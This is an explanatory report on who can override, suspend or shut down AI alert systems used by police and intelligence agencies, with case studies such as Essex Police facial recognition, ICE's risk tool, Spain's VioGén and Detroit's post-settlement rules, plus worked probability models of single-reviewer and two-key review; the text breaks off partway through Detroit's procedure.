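# Human override and shutdown authority over AI in intelligence and law-enforcement agencies

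## What these systems do and who can stop them

Police forces and intelligence agencies use lead-generating systems, software that picks out people, places, vehicles, faces or messages for officials to investigate. Each output, such as a face match or a flagged phone number, is called an alert. An alert is a reason to investigate, and officials should check it before anyone acts on it. Officials can intervene by rejecting a single alert, suspending the whole system or shutting it down permanently. Agencies, courts, elected bodies and suppliers share these powers, and hardly anyone holds all of them.

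### The main kinds of system

Place-based crime prediction uses records of past offences to rank locations by the chance of another offence there. PredPol, a commercial product that the Los Angeles Police Department used until 2020, marked 500-by-500-foot squares on a map for officers to patrol.

Person-based risk scores rank individuals. *Artificial intelligence frameworks and regulation* (Horsley, 2024) reports that AI helps analysts at MI5, Britain's domestic security service, assess whether someone who watches violent extremist videos is at risk of radicalisation and of committing a terrorist act. Brendan Horsley is New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security and oversees that country's two intelligence agencies.

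Matching systems compare camera images with a list. A number-plate reader checks passing cars against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles, and live facial recognition checks passing faces against photographs of wanted people. Essex Police in England had deployed live facial recognition 77 times by August 2025, using software from the Israeli firm Corsight.

Other systems work on communications. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies target foreigners abroad without a warrant for each one, and analysts then search the collected messages. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group, thinks AI could also "nominate" new targets by their likeness to the hundreds of thousands of past ones. *Full Statement of Miranda Bogen* (Bogen, 2024) describes this as a possibility, not a known programme. She was worried by the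 loose legal standard, under which a Section 702 target need not be a suspected foreign agent or a suspect in any crime.

Language models are the newest of these systems. The FBI reportedly uses one to check summaries of tip-line calls for anything important the call-taker missed. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, spoke in April 2026 of "AI coworkers" that will help analysts draft and edit their judgments and will sort material for them to review, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026).

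A poor model does little harm at the tip line, because a person has already heard the call. When a model sorts the material first, analysts read what it passes up and may never see the rest. Horsley (2026), in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, was reassured to find that neither New Zealand agency relied on AI outputs for decisions, and that they used AI for jobs such as triage. That reassurance is fair but limited, because reviewers can only reject alerts they see and have no way to correct the software when it fails to flag something.

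### One alert, from camera to street

Suppose a police force parks a camera van outside a railway station, and 20,000 people walk past. One of them, Mr Hale, looks a little like a man wanted for robbery.

The first chance to intervene comes before Mr Hale arrives, when a senior officer approves the photographs on the watchlist and can remove any of them. A longer list produces more false alerts. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested Corsight's software and found a false match for about 1 face in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000 images, and 1 in 57,000 with a list of 1,800. At those rates, the Saturday crowd would produce three or four false alerts each week with the longer list and about one every three weeks with the shorter list.

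As Mr Hale passes, the software converts his face into a string of numbers, compares it with each photograph and scores how similar they are. Nobody can step in during the comparison, because it takes only a moment, and only changing the algorithm would alter it. Suppose his highest score is 58.

The software raises an alert only if that score is above a set threshold. Essex Police ran its system at 55, so a score of 58 would produce an alert. At 60, the system would not flag Mr Hale, but it would also miss more of the people the police are looking for. In a University of Cambridge trial with paid actors, the system at 55 identified only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist (the National Physical Laboratory got 89% under its own test conditions). Whoever sets the threshold therefore allows or suppresses many alerts with one decision, and may do so on poor information. Essex Police had announced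 a threshold of "0.6 or above", a figure that came from tests of a different company's algorithm, according to Biometric Update.

An officer in the van now sees Mr Hale's face beside the wanted man's and can reject the match. She has only a few seconds to do so, and her decision applies only to this alert. How well people make such decisions is a question for experiments. If she accepts the match, her supervisor can still tell the officers on the pavement to hold back, or pack up the van for the day. The officer who approaches Mr Hale can ask his name and let him go. If that officer arrests him anyway, the custody sergeant can refuse to detain him. Any of these people can end the matter, but the later they do, the worse off Mr Hale is.

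### Override, suspension and shutdown

An override is a human decision to reject or change one output while the system keeps running, such as rejecting Mr Hale's match. A suspension temporarily stops a whole system or one of its functions. A shutdown is a stop that officials intend to be permanent, and it ends data collection and access to the system.

Essex Police suspended its facial recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias problems. It last deployed the system on 26 August 2025, but the public learned of the pause only in March 2026, from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* left unclear what had prompted the decision. ZDNet Korea's *영국 경찰, 인종 편향 논란에 '실시간 안면 인식' 사용 일시 중단* (2026) reports that the force had commissioned two studies,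 got conflicting answers and stopped as a precaution. The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups. The Cambridge team found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly. In its trial of 188 volunteers, 4 of the 6 misidentifications also involved Black people, who made up about 24% of the observations, though six errors are weak evidence. The force paused the system rather than shutting it down, and by late March 2026 it was working with its software supplier on improvements and preparing to resume.

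Authority over one of these stops does not give authority over the others. The officer in the van could reject every alert, but the cameras would keep scanning and the next shift might accept the same matches. The chief constable can suspend the system, but that does not help a person already under arrest, whose case is now with prosecutors and courts. A city council may be able to end the contract, but its councillors cannot remove an individual match. Even after a shutdown, a force that has given up its own software may still ask a neighbouring force to run a search.

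### The oversight chain

An oversight chain is the ordered set of people and bodies who can override, suspend or shut down a system, together with the reports they depend on. The table shows a typical chain. The times are approximate, and the powers differ between countries.

| Who | What they can stop | How fast | What they must know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One alert | Seconds to minutes | What triggered the alert, and how often such alerts are wrong |
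| Supervisor | Action on an alert, or one operation | Minutes to hours | That reviewers have doubts, or that an encounter went badly |
| Programme owner | A function, or the whole system for a time; also sets thresholds and lists | Hours to days | Error rates, override counts, complaints |
| Agency head or chief AI officer | Any system the agency runs, for a time or for good | Days to weeks | That the system exists, what it is for, how it did in tests |
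| Agency lawyers and inspectors general | Lawyers can withhold approval; inspectors general mostly recommend | Days for lawyers, months for inspectors | Written records, usage logs, access to staff |
| Courts and outside watchdogs | Courts: a warrant, a piece of evidence or a programme. Watchdogs: anything from a binding order to a public report | Hours in an emergency, usually months or years | That software played a part in the case |
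| Legislature or council | Money, legal authority or the contract | Months to years | That the system exists, what it costs and what it does |
| Supplier | Updates, access or the service itself | Minutes, if it hosts the software | How the customer uses the product |

Faster interventions usually have a narrower effect. The people who can act within seconds can stop one alert, while a legislature can end a programme but may need a year and knows only what lower levels report to it. Suppliers are an exception, since a company that hosts the software can act both quickly and broadly.

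Reports to senior officials deserve as much attention as the powers to override or shut down a system. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024), a US research and advocacy group, urged a federal watchdog to ask intelligence agencies how often human reviewers override automated outputs. That rate summarises thousands of small decisions in a form a programme owner can use. For example, if reviewers reject nine alerts in ten, the alert threshold is probably too low. A rejection rate of zero is harder to interpret, because the software may be very accurate or the reviewers may have stopped checking its alerts.

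Arthur Sidney, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, argued in the FedScoop article *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* that agencies count human reviewers without asking what authority those reviewers have. He wants each agency, before it deploys a system, to designate officials with the power to override or suspend it.

### How secrecy changes the chain

A police alert tends to lead to action that people can see. Mr Hale knows that officers stopped him, and if they charge him, his lawyer can ask why. Campaigners can also demand documents. Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, obtained Essex Police's equality assessment under freedom-of-information law, and by May 2025 experts were calling it incoherent. Disclosure is patchy, as the long silence about the Essex pause shows, but outsiders can at least find out that a police system exists and argue about it.

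An intelligence alert may lead to a watchlist entry or a wiretap that the subject never learns about. There is often no defendant and no public record, so oversight depends almost entirely on what the agency reports to its minister, court or watchdog. EPIC described a "double black box", in which an opaque institution uses opaque software. It also pointed out that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises Section 702 mostly in secret, had reprimanded agencies for failing to disclose their own non-compliance.

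Intelligence agencies' use of AI is also less regulated. European legislators exempted national security from the EU's AI Act. New Zealand's two intelligence agencies have not signed the country's Algorithm Charter, in which public bodies promise people a way to challenge decisions informed by algorithms. Intelligence warrants there authorise the intrusion, not the use of AI as such, so the warrant process does not test the software. Horsley also found in 2024 that analysts had no duty to label intelligence derived from AI, so a minister could approve an operation without knowing that the case for it relied partly on AI.

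Watchdogs with security clearance provide partial oversight. In the *IGIS work programme 2026 27*, Horsley, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, committed to monitoring the agencies' use of AI, asking for information, opening an inquiry where one seems necessary and reporting what he can. These steps do not include ordering an agency to stop using an AI system.

In the United States the governing text for intelligence and defence AI is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. He made commanders, directors and agency heads accountable for lawful use, and required systems to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor them and "take corrective action as needed". The memorandum names no official who must hold a power to suspend. It left the detail to a governance policy due within 90 days, which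 officials were to keep close to the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". (Newer federal documents may call the same technology "super intelligence", a term that Trump has told the executive branch to use, as MeriTalk's *Federal CISO* reported.)

The Biden-era order that the memorandum replaced came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, identified high-impact ones and set minimum safeguards. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* objects that the new text provides nothing of the kind. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read the June directives as a turn towards caution. Both can be right, since Klare was comparing the directives with Trump's own earlier hands-off approach and EPIC was comparing the memorandum with Biden's rules. EPIC's comparison matters more for the question of who can stop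 a system, because a ban on a use applies without anyone having to notice a problem and order a halt.

The director of the National Security Agency can act quickly across US agencies. A companion memorandum on cybersecurity lets the director issue government-wide emergency directives for national security systems, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*. This power concerns security, and it doesn't clearly cover a tool that is secure but gives wrong results.

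### Where the chain can fail

Even if every post in the chain is filled, the system may keep running when it should stop. The reviewer at the bottom may defer to the system because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead a person to reject it. Bogen warned of this, and of reviewers who lower a system's threshold and let more errors through. She also used the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of an official who nominally oversees a system and takes the blame for it, without the training or opportunity to control it.

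The overseer may never hear of the system. In an example from signals intelligence rather than AI, New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau hosted a foreign agency's system between 2013 and 2020 without its minister's approval, according to Newshub's *NZ spies hosted intelligence system deployed by 'foreign agency'* (2024). Cheng (2024), in *NZ spy agency slammed for hosting foreign spying without telling minister*, reported that the bureau itself could not see what the system was helping to bring about, including military strikes. A minister has the right to refuse such an arrangement, but could not use that right here because nobody had told the minister about it.

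Sometimes the person with the authority to stop a system knows enough to use it and still does not. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, has said his agency will take "smart risks" with AI and "course correct as we go", which assumes that somebody will correct course in time. The Essex case is milder than its critics suggest. Big Brother Watch complained in March 2026 that it had warned the force almost a year earlier, and that police had scanned 2.5 million people before the pause. But according to the force's own deployment list, the scanning ended about three months after the criticism of May 2025.

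An official's order to shut down a system may not take full effect if the software runs on a supplier's servers or a partner agency keeps a copy. The White House has so far worried about the opposite case, in which a supplier stops a system that the government wants to run. In a June memorandum, it told agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable or materially modify a system they depend on without federal knowledge and approval. Whether the government can stop a system that a supplier hosts will depend on the other terms of those contracts.

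## The officer or analyst who reviews each alert

The first person who can stop a wrong alert is usually an officer or analyst of fairly low rank. To reject an alert for a good reason, this reviewer needs evidence that did not come from the software, time to examine it, training in how the system fails, and superiors who will not punish the rejection. The difficulty of the job depends on the share of alerts that are wrong, which can be very high when targets are rare.

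### Why most alerts about rare targets are wrong

Suppose an agency scans one million people, of whom 100 are real targets. Its software has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100. It also has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags about 1,000 of the other 999,900 people. The agency's reviewers receive about 1,090 alerts, of which 90, or about 8%, are for real targets.

A supplier could truthfully call this software 99.9% accurate, since it misclassifies only about 1,010 of the million people. Most alerts are still wrong because the base rate, the share of real targets in the population, is only one in ten thousand. If 10,000 of the million people were targets, the same software would produce 9,000 true alerts and 990 false ones, so about 90% would be right.

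A reviewer improves on this only if she can tell true alerts from false ones. The table shows the average results for two reviewers with different habits.

| Review | True alerts accepted | False alerts accepted | Share of accepted alerts that are right | Real targets missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 10 |
| Rejects 90% of false alerts and 5% of true ones | 85.5 | 100 | 46% | 14.5 |
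| Accepts 95% of everything | 85.5 | 950 | 8% | 14.5 |

A reviewer who accepts 95% of true and false alerts alike does slight harm, because she rejects four or five real targets without making the alerts she passes on any more reliable.

The general rule is easiest to see in odds. Before review, the odds that an alert is right are 90 to 1,000, or 0.09. Review multiplies those odds by the share of true alerts accepted, divided by the share of false alerts accepted. For the careful reviewer that ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5, which lifts the odds to 0.855, or a 46% chance. For the reviewer who accepts nearly everything it is 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, and nothing changes. (A second reviewer would multiply the odds again, provided that he did not repeat the first one's mistakes.)

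The careful reviewer rejects about 83% of the alerts she sees, which a manager could mistake for obstruction. She also needs time, since reviewing 1,090 alerts takes about six hours at 20 seconds each but about 182 hours, or more than four working weeks, at ten minutes each. More than half of the alerts she accepts are still wrong, so an officer who makes an arrest based on one without further inquiry is more likely than not to arrest the wrong person.

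### Evidence that did not come from the software

Automation bias can cause a reviewer to make two kinds of error, according to the research review in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021). In an error of commission, the reviewer follows the system's advice even though other evidence contradicts it. In an error of omission, the reviewer fails to act because the system raised no alert.

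Wrongful arrests after face matches are mostly errors of commission. The largest recent inquiry into them is The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognision software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) says the Post's reporters found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people on a face match without other evidence, against the standards that applied to them. In most cases the police had not gathered basic information such as alibis and had ignored contrary evidence. Best of AI's summary, *Arrested by AI* (2025), says the reporters reviewed 23 departments and that police in one report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". A similarity score, like Mr Hale's 58 outside the station, is not the probability that two photographs show the same person.

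The Post counted eight people whom police had wrongly arrested, and gave two examples of departments that paid settlements of $300,000. An error rate can't be calculated from the eight arrests or the 15 departments, because nobody knows how many searches led to an arrest. Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025) repeats the Post's warning that the eight are probably a small sample, since most departments don't have to disclose when they use the technology.

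A witness who confirms a face match may only be repeating the software's error. Face-matching software searches for people who resemble the suspect, so when it is wrong it tends to return a lookalike. A detective who then shows a witness the lookalike's photograph makes a mistaken identification more likely. Police relied on problematic witness statements in six cases, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *Arrested by AI* (2025). An alibi or a DNA test is a much better check because it does not depend on what anyone looks like.

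Commentators disagree about whether the police alone are to blame for wrongful arrests that follow false facial recognition matches. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* blames the police, who made arrests without the corroboration that the law requires. The American Civil Liberties Union, which sued Detroit's police over the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, also blames the technology, because false matches are common and police keep making the same predictable mistakes with them. The ACLU's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* includes two recent cases. US marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 on a warrant that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained, and police in Orlando, Florida, arrested Beau Burgess the following month. Both explanations fit the evidence, but they point to different remedies, because a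 better algorithm would return fewer wrong names but would not make detectives check alibis.

Officers who watch a live camera feed have even less information, since they may see only two faces side by side. Green cites a study by Fussey and Murray of live facial recognition in London, in which police judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

### Time to look

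The best-known claims about review time concern a military system called Lavender. According to Fortune (2024), the Israeli army reportedly used it to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics they shared with militants, and its list of potential targets at one point reached 37,000 people. The journalist Yuval Abraham first described the system in +972 Magazine in April 2024. In a passage from his article reproduced in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source said officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

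At that pace, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Abraham's sources also said the army knew the system was only 90% accurate in identifying militants. If that means nine in ten of the people on the list were militants, about 3,700 were not. Confirming that someone is male would remove any women among those 3,700 but none of the men, who would account for most of the mistakes.

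The army denies this account. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that it rejects "outright" the claim that its AI tools form part of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes the army's statement that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. The army also describes the software as a tool for managing intelligence, according to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* from the British defence think tank RUSI.

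The evidence against the army comes from six unnamed intelligence officers, and the 20-second figure comes from one source's description of normal practice. The Guardian received the officers' accounts before +972 published, according to The Washington Times (2024), but its report is not separate confirmation because these were the same six people. Fortune could not verify what they said. The army's statement describes what analysts must do, while the officers described what they did, so both may be accurate. An agency can require analysts to examine every target independently and still give them a workload that leaves no time to do so. Records of how long each review took would settle much of the dispute.

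RUSI suggests that automation bias, analyst fatigue and pressure to produce large numbers of targets probably all contributed to any hurried review. Police and intelligence managers control the fatigue and the pressure when they set how many alerts each reviewer must clear in a shift.

### Room to disagree

A reviewer may have evidence and time and still follow the software because her superiors would overrule her if she disagreed. The clearest measurements of this come from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and detains immigrants.

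In 2013 ICE officers began using a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whom to hold. An officer asks a detainee up to 178 questions, according to Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*, and the program estimates the danger to the public and the risk that the person will flee. The Intercept (2020) lists its four original outputs as detention without bond, detention with a possibility of bond, release, and referral to a human supervisor. Agency data that the New York Civil Liberties Union obtained show that ICE removed the bond option in 2015. (An ICE spokesman told Vice that the program could still make recommendations on bond.)

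In 2017 ICE also removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment tool could make. The Department of Homeland Security said it wanted the program to match President Trump's order to end "catch and release", according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. ICE's spokesman pointed out that deportation officers always made the final decision. He was formally right, because officers could still release anyone they could have released before.

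*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions made just before ICE changed the software on 5 June 2017 with decisions made just after. The people ICE arrested were unlikely to have changed overnight, so a sudden jump in the results would be hard to explain except by the new software. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The program now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, and ICE had also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. Officers disagreed with recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before. When they did order a release, their supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

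While the program still recommended release, these officers rejected that recommendation well over half the time, but they almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. Hausman knows of no other setting with this pattern. In one study of criminal cases, judges rejected 57% of recommendations to divert a defendant and 27% of recommendations against diversion. Hausman suggests that ICE officers may have deferred because, unlike judges, they answer to supervisors. Some officers may also have preferred detention from the start, as their many rejections of "release" suggest, and the two motives can't be separated with these data. ICE also changed the flight-risk scores at the same time as it removed the release recommendation, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated either.

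Critics also often cite the number of people without criminal histories whom ICE detained, which roughly tripled from 2016 to more than 43,000 in 2017, according to a news report quoted in the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. This is weaker evidence than Hausman's because it compares whole years, and many things other than the software changed when Trump took office.

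The New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a public-defence group, brought a class action against ICE's New York office in 2020. They later accused the agency of continuing to use the program after a court had ordered it to stop, according to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*. The case ended in a settlement that secured a fair release assessment for people the office arrests, Nguyen reported for the Davis Vanguard.

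### What a 95% acceptance rate means

Police in Spain have used an Interior Ministry system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a form about the case, the program calculates a risk level, and the police choose protective measures to match. For a woman at the lowest level they may make occasional discreet checks, while a woman at the highest gets an alarm button, so the worst mistake is a score that is too low. Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the current rulebook, counts more than 831,500 women and over 7.1 million risk assessments since the system began.

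Officers accept the program's score about 95% of the time. Spanish officials gave that figure to the New York Times, whose report appeared as The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the same number to a 2014 study, and Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by a Spanish foundation, also reports it. All three may well be repeating one old measurement, so they can't be treated as separate findings, and the rate may be different today.

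The 95% figure cannot prove Eticas's conclusion that police were in effect leaving the decision to an algorithm, because the right acceptance rate depends on how often the score is wrong. In the example of the million people, accepting 95% of alerts was useless because about 92% of those alerts were false. VioGén's low scores are much more reliable. According to Interior Ministry figures in The Star, about 8% of the women it rated at negligible risk and 14% of those it rated at low risk later reported further harm. An officer who accepted every low score would therefore usually be right, or at least would rarely learn of a mistake, since some women do not report a second attack.

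The override rate also misses some disagreement. The officer who reviews the score often filled in the form herself, and she can complete it again as new information arrives, with up to 72 hours before the result becomes final. An officer who doubts a score may therefore change it by finding better answers to the form's questions, without overriding the program. The override rates that EPIC wants from agencies would be more useful alongside a record of what happened when the reviewer disagreed.

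By 2024, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom police had assessed with VioGén. In a judicial review of 98 of those killings, 55 of the women had a negligible or low score. That is a poor record for a warning system, but judging the program also requires knowing what share of all assessed women received such scores. Martínez Garay (2025) urges caution on this point in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*. A University of Valencia team she led found an earlier version of VioGén good at identifying low risk but weaker at identifying high risk, since many women with high scores were not attacked again. Police protection probably prevented some of those attacks. Killings are so rare that any attempt to predict them produces many false alarms. The team also complained that the ministry published too little data for outsiders to check the system properly.

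In 2020 Spain's National Court ruled against the Interior Ministry because the Civil Guard, one of the national police forces, had poorly protected a woman who reported her husband. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) explains that the risk-assessment software had rated her risk as low, and that the officers, without further inquiry, recorded it as "not appreciable", an even lower level. Their override made the software's estimate worse.

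The Spanish government announced an overhaul in January 2025, after questions about how well the system worked (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). The new rules, which took effect on 30 June 2025, abolish the "not appreciable" level and let officers raise the program's result but not lower it, based on signs that the form does not capture. Officers must also try to check their information against several sources, such as witnesses, relatives and documents, and keep "don't know" answers low in number.

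Letting officers raise a score but not lower it suits a system whose worst error is to leave someone unprotected. But an officer who thinks a score is too high must wait for a reassessment. Martínez Garay thinks false alarms are acceptable for police purposes, because protecting a woman barely restricts the rights of the man she has accused. She would object if judges began to impose restrictions on him automatically because of a high score. Police time is also limited, and the Ministerio del Interior tells officers to inform their superiors when a case requires more protection than they can provide.

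It is too early to say whether the new rules work. In March 2026 Madrid's regional government asked for a review of the risk protocols because three of the last four women killed in the region had low scores (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). Four deaths are too few to show a trend, but they show that an officer's power to raise a score protects women only if the officer learns of a reason to use it.

### Whether human review excuses bad tools

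Green argues that governments should stop treating the human reviewer as their main safeguard. He examined 41 policy documents, mostly proposed or enacted laws, that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some forbid decisions based "solely" on automation, a rule an agency can satisfy by having someone approve the algorithm's output without scrutiny. Others let officials depart from the algorithm's advice or require "meaningful" oversight, but none defines "meaningful" precisely.

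Green argues that people cannot do what human-oversight policies ask of them. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they follow bad advice and reject good advice. He therefore argues that a human-oversight rule reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a tool that it might otherwise have had to improve or abandon. When the tool does harm, a junior official takes the blame, in what Bogen called the "moral crumple zone". Green's example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court had serious worries about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, but allowed judges to use it in sentencing on condition that they kept their own discretion.

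He concludes that officials should fix or stop using an algorithm if they trust it only when people override it often. This is persuasive for a risk score that largely determines what happens to someone, as at ICE, but less so for software that searches for rare targets. In the example of the million people, the software usefully cuts the search to about 1,090 names, but a good reviewer still has to reject most of them. We should therefore expect a high override rate in such searches even when the software is decent and the reviewers are competent.

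The main reply to Green is that trained reviewers catch errors when they have information of their own. Green himself cites a 2020 evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania decide which families to investigate. Staff there overrode many of the algorithm's errors. But he also cites other research in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgments worse, and he thinks the evidence overall supports his view.

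The two sets of findings may differ because the reviewers had different information. Child-welfare staff can read the report that someone made about the family, whereas officers watching a live feed in London had little besides the faces that the computer had already compared. This explanation fits the cases, though nobody has tested it across them, and it would mean that independent evidence matters more than training. In studies that Green reviews, automation bias persisted after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its result did not help much either, and sometimes led people to trust it more when it was wrong.

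Most of this research dates from 2021 or earlier, and much of it tested numerical scores, sometimes on volunteers in simulated cases. An analyst who checks a language model's summary has a different task and may have to reread the original material to notice what the model left out.

Green would require an agency to justify each high-stakes algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed human review works, and to obtain public approval. An intelligence agency could hardly publish such a document in full, though it could give one to a watchdog with security clearance. The agency could gather the evidence with a simple test, mixing alerts it knows to be true or false into a reviewer's ordinary queue and recording the share of each that she accepts. Those two rates are enough for the odds calculation, and if they are equal, the review does not help separate true alerts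 from false ones.

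## Two-key and consensus designs

Agencies that distrust a lone reviewer often use a two-key design, which requires two people or bodies to agree separately before an action is taken. Officials use it to confirm a single alert, to let a system run, or to stop one, and its effect depends on which. When two people must confirm a face match, either can prevent a wrongful arrest by refusing, but the same rule applied to suspending the software lets either one keep a faulty system running. A consensus rule goes further and requires everyone with authority over the system to agree.

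### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers check the same false alert, and each wrongly confirms it with probability *e*. If their mistakes are independent, both confirm it with probability *e*². With *e* = 0.2, one reviewer confirms 20% of false alerts, and both confirm 4%.

Two officers who look at the same blurred photograph will tend to make the same mistakes, though, and automation bias pulls both of them towards the computer's answer. The correlation *r* measures how far their mistakes coincide, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The probability that both wrongly confirm the alert is then:

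*e*² + *r* · *e*(1 − *e*)

The added term is the covariance of the two reviewers' mistakes, which is the extra chance that both make the same mistake. With *e* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, it is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08, which raises the total from 4% to 12%. When one reviewer makes a mistake, the other makes it too 60% of the time. At *r* = 1, the pair passes 20% of false alerts, as many as one reviewer would alone.

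A second reviewer also rejects some real targets. In the earlier search of a million people, the careful reviewer accepted 95% of the 90 true alerts and 10% of the 1,000 false ones. The table adds a second, equally careful reviewer.

| Who must accept the alert | True alerts accepted | False alerts accepted | Share of accepted alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 85.5 | 100 | 46% |
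| Two reviewers, unrelated decisions | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Two reviewers, correlation of 0.5 | 83 | 55 | 60% |

If the colleague sees only the 185 or so alerts that the first reviewer accepted, at ten minutes each, the second review adds about 31 hours to the original 182. But the colleague would then know that the first reviewer had accepted every one of them, which probably raises the correlation. A manager could mix in some rejected alerts and hide the earlier verdicts, though this would take more hours.

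### Why the same rule is dangerous for stopping

Suppose a programme owner, an agency lawyer and a technical inspector share the power to stop a system, and each would independently decide to stop a faulty one in a given year with probability 0.3. The chance of a stop is 66% (1 − 0.7³) if any one of them can act alone, but only 2.7% (0.3³) if all three must agree.

People also stop systems that work well, so the last column of the next table assumes that each keyholder would wrongly stop such a system with probability 0.05.

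| Who must agree to a stop | Chance of stopping a faulty system | Chance of stopping a sound system |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 66% | 14% |
| Any two of the three | 22% | 0.7% |
| All three | 2.7% | 0.01% |

If any keyholder could act alone, an agency with 100 systems, ten of them faulty, would on average stop six or seven faulty systems and 13 sound ones, so about two stops in three would be mistakes. Requiring two keyholders to agree would nearly eliminate mistaken stops, but almost eight of the ten faulty systems would keep running.

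The harm from a mistaken stop depends on its length. A force loses little if it switches off a sound camera system for a day, but may lose a great deal if it shuts down a search tool during a kidnapping. It therefore seems sensible to let any one official order a short suspension and to require wider agreement for a shutdown. The agency also needs a rule about restarting, because a programme owner who can switch the system back on alone may end a lawyer's suspension within hours.

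These figures assume that the three officials judge independently. If they all rely on the same error report, they will tend to act together or not at all, and in the extreme case the chance of a stop is 30% under every rule. Giving three people the power to stop a system therefore adds very little over giving it to one person if all three depend on the same source of information.

A permanently authorised system keeps running until somebody acts to stop it. If the authorisation instead expires every few months unless every keyholder renews it, any one of them can end it by withholding a signature. By contrast, under the White House's June memorandum, a supplier that discovers a fault needs the government's agreement to switch the system off.

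### Two people for one face match

The EU's AI Act uses a two-key design for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by features such as their faces. Paragraph 5 of the oversight rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, bars an organisation from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

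The word "separately" should keep the correlation down, but the Act's explanatory notes require little in practice. Under *Recital 73*, both people may work for the same organisation, one may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system's logs to record each check. Two officers side by side in a van could meet that standard by each pressing a button. If one says "that's him" before the other looks, the log shows two checks although only one officer decided independently.

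The paragraph has no emergency procedure. Instead it allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, wherever EU or national law considers a double check disproportionate. A police chief in a hurry therefore can't waive the second check on her own authority, but a legislature can remove it for every officer in the country. This is a large gap, because police and border officers are the people most likely to detain someone after a false match. (Even an exempt force must use a system that allows an officer to disregard or reverse its output.)

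If one checker refuses to confirm a match, the organisation cannot act on it, but Article 14(5) does not require the organisation to delete the match or prevent it from asking a third person. If each checker independently confirms a false match 20% of the time (*e* = 0.2), an organisation that needs two confirmations would accept a false match 10.4% of the time when it can ask three people, compared with 4% when it can ask only two.

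### Detroit's five signatures

Detroit's police work under stricter rules on facial recognition, which they accepted to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams. Police had arrested him at home, in front of his wife and two children, for a watch theft he did not commit. White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported that the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to change its use of the technology. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, sets out the new procedure.

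1. A detective with facial-recognition training sends a still image to the department's Crime Intelligence Unit. The crime must be a homicide, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault or first-degree home invasion.
2. An examiner rejects the request if the image is too poor, or if there is no reasonable suspicion that the person in it had a role in the crime. Otherwise the examiner searches a statewide collection of photographs that includes mug shots.
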